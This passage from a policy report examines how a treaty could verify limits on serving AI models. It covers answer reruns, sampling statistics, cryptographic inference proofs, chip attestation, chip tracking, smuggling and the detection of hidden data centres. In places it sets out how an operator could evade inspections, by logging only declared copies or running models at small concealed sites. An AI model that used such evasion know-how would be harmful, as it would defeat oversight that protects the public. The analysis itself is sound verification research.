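Testing a service from outside, as any customer can, would be simpler. Moonshot AI did this with companies that serve its Kimi K2 model, and Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors' versions were only 61 to 72 percent similar to a reference version in how they used software tools. Such a gap could come from poor settings rather than a different model. Statistical tests can compare a service's answers with those of a reference copy without needing its logs, but Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that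 they fail when the operator uses another model for 20 percent of requests or fewer. An operator might also treat requests that look like tests differently. An inspector who can sample real traffic avoids both problems.

A mismatch could come from a bug rather than cheating. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its service had gone unnoticed for weeks, even though it kept the model from choosing its most likely tokens and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. An agreement would need a way for operators to explain such faults, much as New START had a commission for disputes.

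### How many answers to check

The arithmetic is the same as for finding overloaded missiles. If an undeclared model answers a fraction f of the logged requests, and the inspector checks n of those requests at random, the chance of picking at least one of that model's answers is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Share answered by an undeclared model | 10 checks | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | Checks for a 95% chance |
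|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 29,956 |

Ten checks a year would be far too few for a data center, but a cluster could do thousands, because rerunning an answer doesn't require travel to a missile site. If 1 percent of the answers violate the limit, an inspector needs 299 random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding a violation, whether the log has a million entries or a billion. A much smaller fraction can still matter, since 0.01 percent of a billion requests is 100,000 answers.

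Inspectors should probably sample tokens rather than requests, so that longer tasks are more likely to be checked. A data center might answer 999,000 ordinary requests of 1,000 tokens each, and also run 1,000 long agent tasks of a million tokens each on an undeclared model. Those tasks are 0.1 percent of the requests, so checking 100 random requests would have about a 10 percent chance of finding one. But they produce about half the tokens, so if the inspector picked ten tokens at random and checked the work around each, the chance of finding a violation would be 99.9 percent.

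The formula assumes that checks never make mistakes, but false alarms can change the result a lot. Suppose checks wrongly flag 1 percent of honest answers. Out of 300 checks on an honest operator, about three would fail. The inspector might therefore accuse an operator only after ten failures, which an honest operator would reach in about one in 1,000 inspections. An operator that used an undeclared model for 1 percent of its requests would average only about six failures, so the chance of catching it would fall from 95 percent to about 8 percent.

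An inspector could avoid most of this loss by following up each failure with a more exact test. The parties could also require software that always adds numbers in the same order. A rerun on the same type of accelerator would then match exactly, and a single different token would mean something had changed. The operator would lose some freedom to tune its software for speed.

### Cryptographic proof

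A cryptographic proof lets an inspector check a model's answer without rerunning the model or trusting a cluster. The operator commits to the weights and to the intermediate numbers the model calculated. The proof software turns the steps of the calculation into equations and combines them into polynomials, which have the required values only if every step was correct. It then checks those values at random points the operator could not predict.

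A few points are enough because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the degree is one million and the software picks from 10^37 possible points, a false calculation has at most a 1 in 10^31 chance of passing a test. The inspector can check the proof quickly, but the operator needs far more computing to make the proof than to produce the answer.

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters. Ong and colleagues describe this as the time to check a proof, but Karvonen and colleagues and Song both describe it as the time to make one, which fits better with other accounts. Ong's group and Karvonen's also treated the 803 seconds as the time for a single token, which would mean 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. That estimate is probably far too high. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) compares a newer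 system with zkLLM per parameter and per token, and the arithmetic is correct only if the 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens.

Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic released FlashProve as open-source software, and Solberg of MoonMath.ai published Sable. The table gives speeds on a single accelerator, but each system used a different type.

| System | Model proved | Tokens proved per second | Keeps weights secret |
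|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | about 2.5 | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 44 | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 111 | Yes |

FlashProve is fast, but according to Solberg, each of its proofs by default covers up to 1,024 tokens of text and checks only the next token. Sable checks every token of an answer and how the software chose each one.

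Proving every answer would still be impractical, because Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as the model takes to compute it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, put FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. But an inspector needs proofs for only a sample of answers. Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens, so 1,000 proofs would take about 26 hours on one accelerator, which would cost around $64 to rent. Even if a much larger model raised that cost a hundredfold, the operator of a big data center could afford it.

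Sable's proofs are large, at 106 to 477 megabytes, and take 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core. They also leak information about the weights, and an inspector could work out the whole model from about 19,000 of them. That is acceptable for open-weight models but not for a company's secret ones. FlashProve's proofs are about 19 megabytes and are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

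To prove a model's answers with either system, an operator would have to serve a version that calculates in whole numbers, but companies normally serve models that use rounded decimals. Solberg found that Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model had the same top token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. Such differences need not make a model much worse. Sable's versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But when Sable's software handled 32 requests at once, it generated text at 79 percent of the speed of a standard compressed version.

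Song's system avoids this by letting the operator serve its normal model. It records the calculation and proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct, allowing for rounding. The chance of catching a bad calculation follows the same formula as before, with pieces of one answer in place of requests. At the default setting, the system is designed to catch an operator that gets at least half of the work wrong. Lowering that threshold to 10 percent requires checking 6.6 times as many pieces. Song has proved full answers only for small models, and a proof for one with 0.6 billion parameters took about 103 times as long as generating the answer.

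An inspector would reduce the work Song's method requires. Without one, the proof software generates its own random choices, and the system needs 315 pieces to guard against a dishonest operator who starts over many times hoping for lucky ones. It needs 153 if the inspector supplies the random numbers and the parties accept an error rate of about one in a million instead of one in a trillion.

Producing proofs may keep getting faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reviewed 20 hardware designs for speeding this up and found that researchers had tested only three of them on machine learning, all with an older kind of network. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

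### Signed statements from the chips

Hardware attestation requires much less of the operator. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. When a server starts, its hardware takes a hash of each piece of software before running it. The inspector sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number and the hashes with its key and returns them. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and the hashes against a list of approved software. If the approved software can load only weights that match the commitment, the signed response also identifies the model.

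A similar check can protect the weights from theft. According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs sketched a design in 2025 in which a separate server releases the keys only if the hashes are correct.

Running an accelerator in this protected mode reduces its output only a little. Song reports that an H100 lost 2.9 percent with 64 requests at once and 15.4 percent with only one. Attestation also works continuously, so the inspector doesn't have to rely on a sample.

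Its weakness is that the evidence comes from a chip in the operator's possession. As noze points out, NVIDIA's documentation for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the scope of its protection. A company worried about hackers may find that acceptable, but a treaty would have to withstand attacks by a government with the chips in its own laboratories. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubted that existing chips were secure enough for that.

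Attestation also depends on trusting the chip's maker. China would have to believe that NVIDIA had not helped the US government fake signatures, and the United States would have to trust Chinese manufacturers in the same way. New START's inspectors could bring their own neutron detector, whereas attestation relies on hardware built into the chip being inspected. According to the workshop report, current versions of attestation also usually don't suit the largest models, which need several terabytes of memory.

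For an agreement between rivals, reruns look like the best starting point. They work on existing accelerators and don't require trust in a chip's secret key, though both sides must trust the cluster. Attestation could give early warning between inspections, and the inspector could ask for a proof when a rerun gave a doubtful result.

### What the inspector can and can't learn

New START let inspectors count reentry vehicles under covers that hid their shape, and the count was all the inspectors needed. A commitment similarly hides a model's weights, but if the answers match the hash, an inspector learns only that the operator is running the same model as before, not what that model can do. Someone would first have to test the model in a place that both sides trust and add its hash to a list of permitted models. A developer that updated its model every week would need a new entry every week,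 and probably a new test.

The logs raise another secrecy problem, one that missiles did not. They contain requests from customers, companies and perhaps government agencies, and an inspector can't check an answer without the request that produced it. A sealed cluster can keep the requests from the inspectors, but the operator has to trust the cluster with them. Even Song's proofs, which hide the weights and the operator's instructions to the model, leave the customer's request and the final answer visible to whoever checks the proofs. Neither country would readily put its military's requests into such a log, and leaving them out would exempt some of the uses that most worry the other country.

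An inspector who knows which model is running still doesn't know how many copies there are. If the log shows which accelerators produced each answer and when, the inspector can estimate the number of copies in use at any hour. Attestation could give a more direct count, with one signed statement from each server.

All these methods check only the work the operator reports. In the earlier example of a data center with room for 12,500 copies and a limit of 1,550, the operator could log everything the permitted copies did and pass every check while the other servers ran a different model and logged nothing. Sampling more answers would not help, because the log would not contain the undeclared ones. The inspector would also have to find out what the remaining accelerators were doing.

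## Finding models served outside declared data centers

An inspector could check every answer from a declared data center and still not know whether the same model was running at an undeclared site. Idle accelerators inside the declared data center are a smaller problem, because the inspector can measure their power use or have the operator switch them off. Undeclared accelerators are much harder to deal with, and methods for checking declared sites often leave them out. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going in and out of a data center but puts undeclared computing "fully outside of the scope".

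Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem. Early inspections of civilian nuclear programs concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, and inspectors now investigate suspect sites based on tips from national intelligence agencies.

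New START's parties tracked missiles with satellites, notices of missiles leaving factories, and a unique identifier on each missile. Hidden missiles were of little use without launchers, which satellites could see. For AI, states could try to keep a model's weights inside a few guarded sites, track accelerators from the factory, or search for the buildings that house the accelerators.

### Keeping the weights in one place

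To monitor all use of a model, inspectors have to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep the weights inside the data center where the developer trained the model, or at a small number of sites, and watch those sites closely, so that nobody has to search the rest of the world for that model. They estimate this approach would take one to five years to develop.

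Containment works only if no copy of the weights has already gotten out. Companies normally guard weights against outside thieves, but under a treaty the guards would also have to stop the developer and its own government, which might want a secret copy. If an engineer copied the weights before the guards arrived, the original file would still be in place, so nothing would be missing to reveal the copy. Containment is therefore best suited to models that developers have not yet trained. Scher and Thiergart want work on containment to start early because it may be the only practical way to monitor inference.

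Containment can't work for models whose weights are already public, such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. States could agree to stop publishing the weights of new models, but they would have to enforce any cap on the existing ones through hardware. Containing newer models would still help, because a hidden site could then run only models whose weights had already got out.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest running one layer of a model in a monitored data center and the rest anywhere, so that nobody could produce an answer without the monitored site. They call this speculative. A party with all the other layers might be able to train a replacement for the missing one.

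### Tracking chips from the factory

Accelerators are easier to track than files because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors at these companies' factories could record each new accelerator and follow it to a declared data center.

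START's inspectors did something similar at the gate of the Votkinsk missile plant. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that New START may have dropped that kind of monitoring because it was expensive and the two countries trusted each other more by then. An AI agreement would probably need such monitoring. The agreement would also have to cover China's own chips, such as the Huawei accelerators in a large data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia (Epoch AI, *Huawei Horinger*).

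Random checks work well for chips that are on a list, but they can't find chips that were never listed. Suppose a country has declared a million AI chips and secretly moved 5,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 600 chips, chosen at random by serial number, they have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing (1 − 0.995^600).

Most existing chips would be easy to list. Five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which has also traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite that count, expect that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. The chip counts appear to be in H100-equivalents, which express computing power as a number of NVIDIA H100 chips.

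Public records are not accurate enough to show where the last million H100-equivalents are. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from its "Other" category. The mistake had inflated its estimate of the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent, which is as many as Koopmanschap and Barten think might be missing.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the one-terabyte model in the earlier example would need 16 of them instead of eight newer chips. A million H100s could hold about 62,500 copies.

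### What smuggling shows

The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents there through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power, and enough to run about 41,000 copies of the model in the example.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI added up public allegations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed investigators had found between 10 and 80 percent of the total. It based its middle guess of 25 percent partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

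Some of the cases show how inspections can fail. In the largest, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The employees allegedly used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. An inspector would therefore have to count the servers and also test the chips inside them, perhaps through hardware attestation.

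Other cases left gaps in the records. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, but NVIDIA found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Investigators can learn from such gaps that chips are missing, but not where they went.

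Chip smuggling is imperfect evidence of how a treaty would work, since China never agreed to the American export controls and selling the chips is legal there. Under a treaty, China might declare the smuggled chips. The United States would still have trouble checking that first declaration, because smuggled chips lack reliable sales records.

### Looking for the buildings

The largest AI data centers are too large to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. That is more than the city of San Diego uses on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in September, has about 946 megawatts.

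Epoch AI finds such sites through company announcements, building permits and satellite images, and often estimates their power from the cooling equipment. About 80 percent of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In August, it judged that a building at Horinger was operating, partly because the cooling fans appeared to be moving in a satellite image.

By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power at 86 sites. The other 56 percent isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on sites that will use at least about 100 megawatts and says smaller ones are harder to find.

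Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a site can get before it looks like any other building. The table combines their descriptions with the DGX B200 server from the earlier example, which has eight accelerators, holds one copy and uses up to 14.3 kilowatts.

| Power for the servers | What is visible from outside | Copies it could hold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this size | about 700 |
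| 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital or supermarket | about 70 |
| 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units | about 7 |

Satellite images can reliably reveal data centers down to about 10 megawatts. One program for spotting data centers in these images found every site above that size in its test and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records also can't single out small sites, since millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the container.

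Scher and Thiergart think a government could probably hide a site with 5,000 accelerators. If each copy of a model needs eight accelerators, the site could hold 625 copies, or 40 percent of the illustrative cap of 1,550. Its servers would use about 8.9 megawatts, just below the level at which satellites reliably detect a site. Three such sites could together hold more copies than the cap allows. If each copy ran 200 agents, as in an earlier example, one site could run 125,000 agents.

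These limits hold only if nobody is trying to hide the building. A government could put accelerators in one of the hundreds of ordinary data centers that already use more than 10 megawatts, or power them with a naval reactor. It could also try building underwater, though according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether that would work on the scale needed to train the largest models. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

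Network traffic probably wouldn't expose a hidden site either. The rack of 72 accelerators that Epoch AI modeled produces about 400,000 tokens per second. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 1.6 megabytes per second, about as much data as a few high-definition video streams.

### Six layers of checks

Each method misses something, so Baker and colleagues propose combining six. They call these "layers" because each could verify compliance largely on its own if fully developed.

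| Layer | What it could detect | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Work that a chip's signed records show to be forbidden; locked chips could also refuse to do it | Chips that a government can't tamper with, and perhaps replacements for millions of existing ones |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | Taps that both sides trust and, for the strongest version, redesigned network hardware |
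| Power and other sensors | Chips that use more power or work more slowly than the declared work explains | Sensors, trusted clusters for reruns, and good predictions of how much power a job needs |
| Whistleblower programs | Hidden sites and false declarations that employees know about | Protection for employees and safe ways to report |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Access to employees |
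| National intelligence | Any violation that spies, hackers or intercepted messages reveal | Little that is new |

Taps and sensors work only where someone has installed them, so at undeclared sites Baker and colleagues would rely on other measures in those two layers. Inspectors could track random samples of chips from the factory until their owners destroy them. Manufacturers could also build tamper-proof servers that block forbidden work, even in a secret building.

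Baker and colleagues consider the verification layers that rely on people the closest to ready, and these have worked before. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, and an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear program in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Scher and Thiergart think states could set up whistleblower programs and interviews in less than a year. They estimate that adding secure processors to existing servers would take one to three years, and that making more secure chips and deploying enough of them would take two to five.

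Replacing the chips would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has several times that much computing power.

Even the full system would miss some computing. Baker and colleagues designed it for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so it might not cover someone using a few hundred chips, or several thousand for a week. They acknowledge that sensors would probably miss small-scale serving because it could fall within the measurements' margin of error. Whistleblowers, interviews and spies might miss it too, because it takes so few people. The remaining methods are the chips' own security features and the network taps, and both need much more research.

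### From training to serving

Baker (2023) is optimistic about treaties on AI, but the paper covers training on large numbers of specialized chips. Baker argues that, with preparation, the main foreseeable obstacles would be no worse than those managed in nuclear arms control. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so states might also accept disclosing the locations of data centers. The preparations include developing affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing their data, and setting up a limited early system that states could quickly strengthen later.

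Fujimoto and Benz (2026) are more pessimistic in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They note that inspectors once used neutron measurements to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same, but write that AI lacks "analogous verification methods" that could detect harmful outcomes in advance.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Fujimoto and Benz's objection is about predicting what a model will do, and an inspector can count chips or copies without predicting anything. The objection matters more when states decide which models to limit.

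Much of Baker's argument also applies to serving models. Inspectors would visit the same kinds of data centers, and operators would have similar secrets to protect. Tracking chips from the factory works the same way whatever the chips are later used for.

But serving is easier to hide than training. Training a large model usually ties thousands of chips together for months, and spreading the work over many sites makes it less efficient. Separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so an operator could spread the 625 copies from the hidden site across about 90 containers with little loss of efficiency. Fewer people would know about it, too. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, but a small team could run an existing model.

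A very large violation would still be hard to hide. To run the 10,950 extra copies in the earlier example, an operator would need 87,600 accelerators and more than 1,500 containers, along with technicians and spare parts. The operator also couldn't sell access to the public without attracting attention, so it would have to use the copies for its own work. Baker's optimism seems reasonable for large violations, provided that states start tracking chips well before the cap takes effect.

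Finding smaller violations requires much stricter rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s, which could hold only one copy of the example model. No satellite could find a group that small. The draft would also use informants, interviews and sting operations against people who trade in unmonitored chips.

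A hidden reserve of chips matters less when the cap is larger. If a country could serve only 1,550 copies, a million unaccounted-for H100s could hold 40 times its limit. If it could serve 500,000, the same chips would let it exceed the limit by 12.5 percent. That share could shrink as new chips enter the tracking system, since the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. An agreement not to serve a particular model at all would have no such margin, because a single container with seven copies would violate it.
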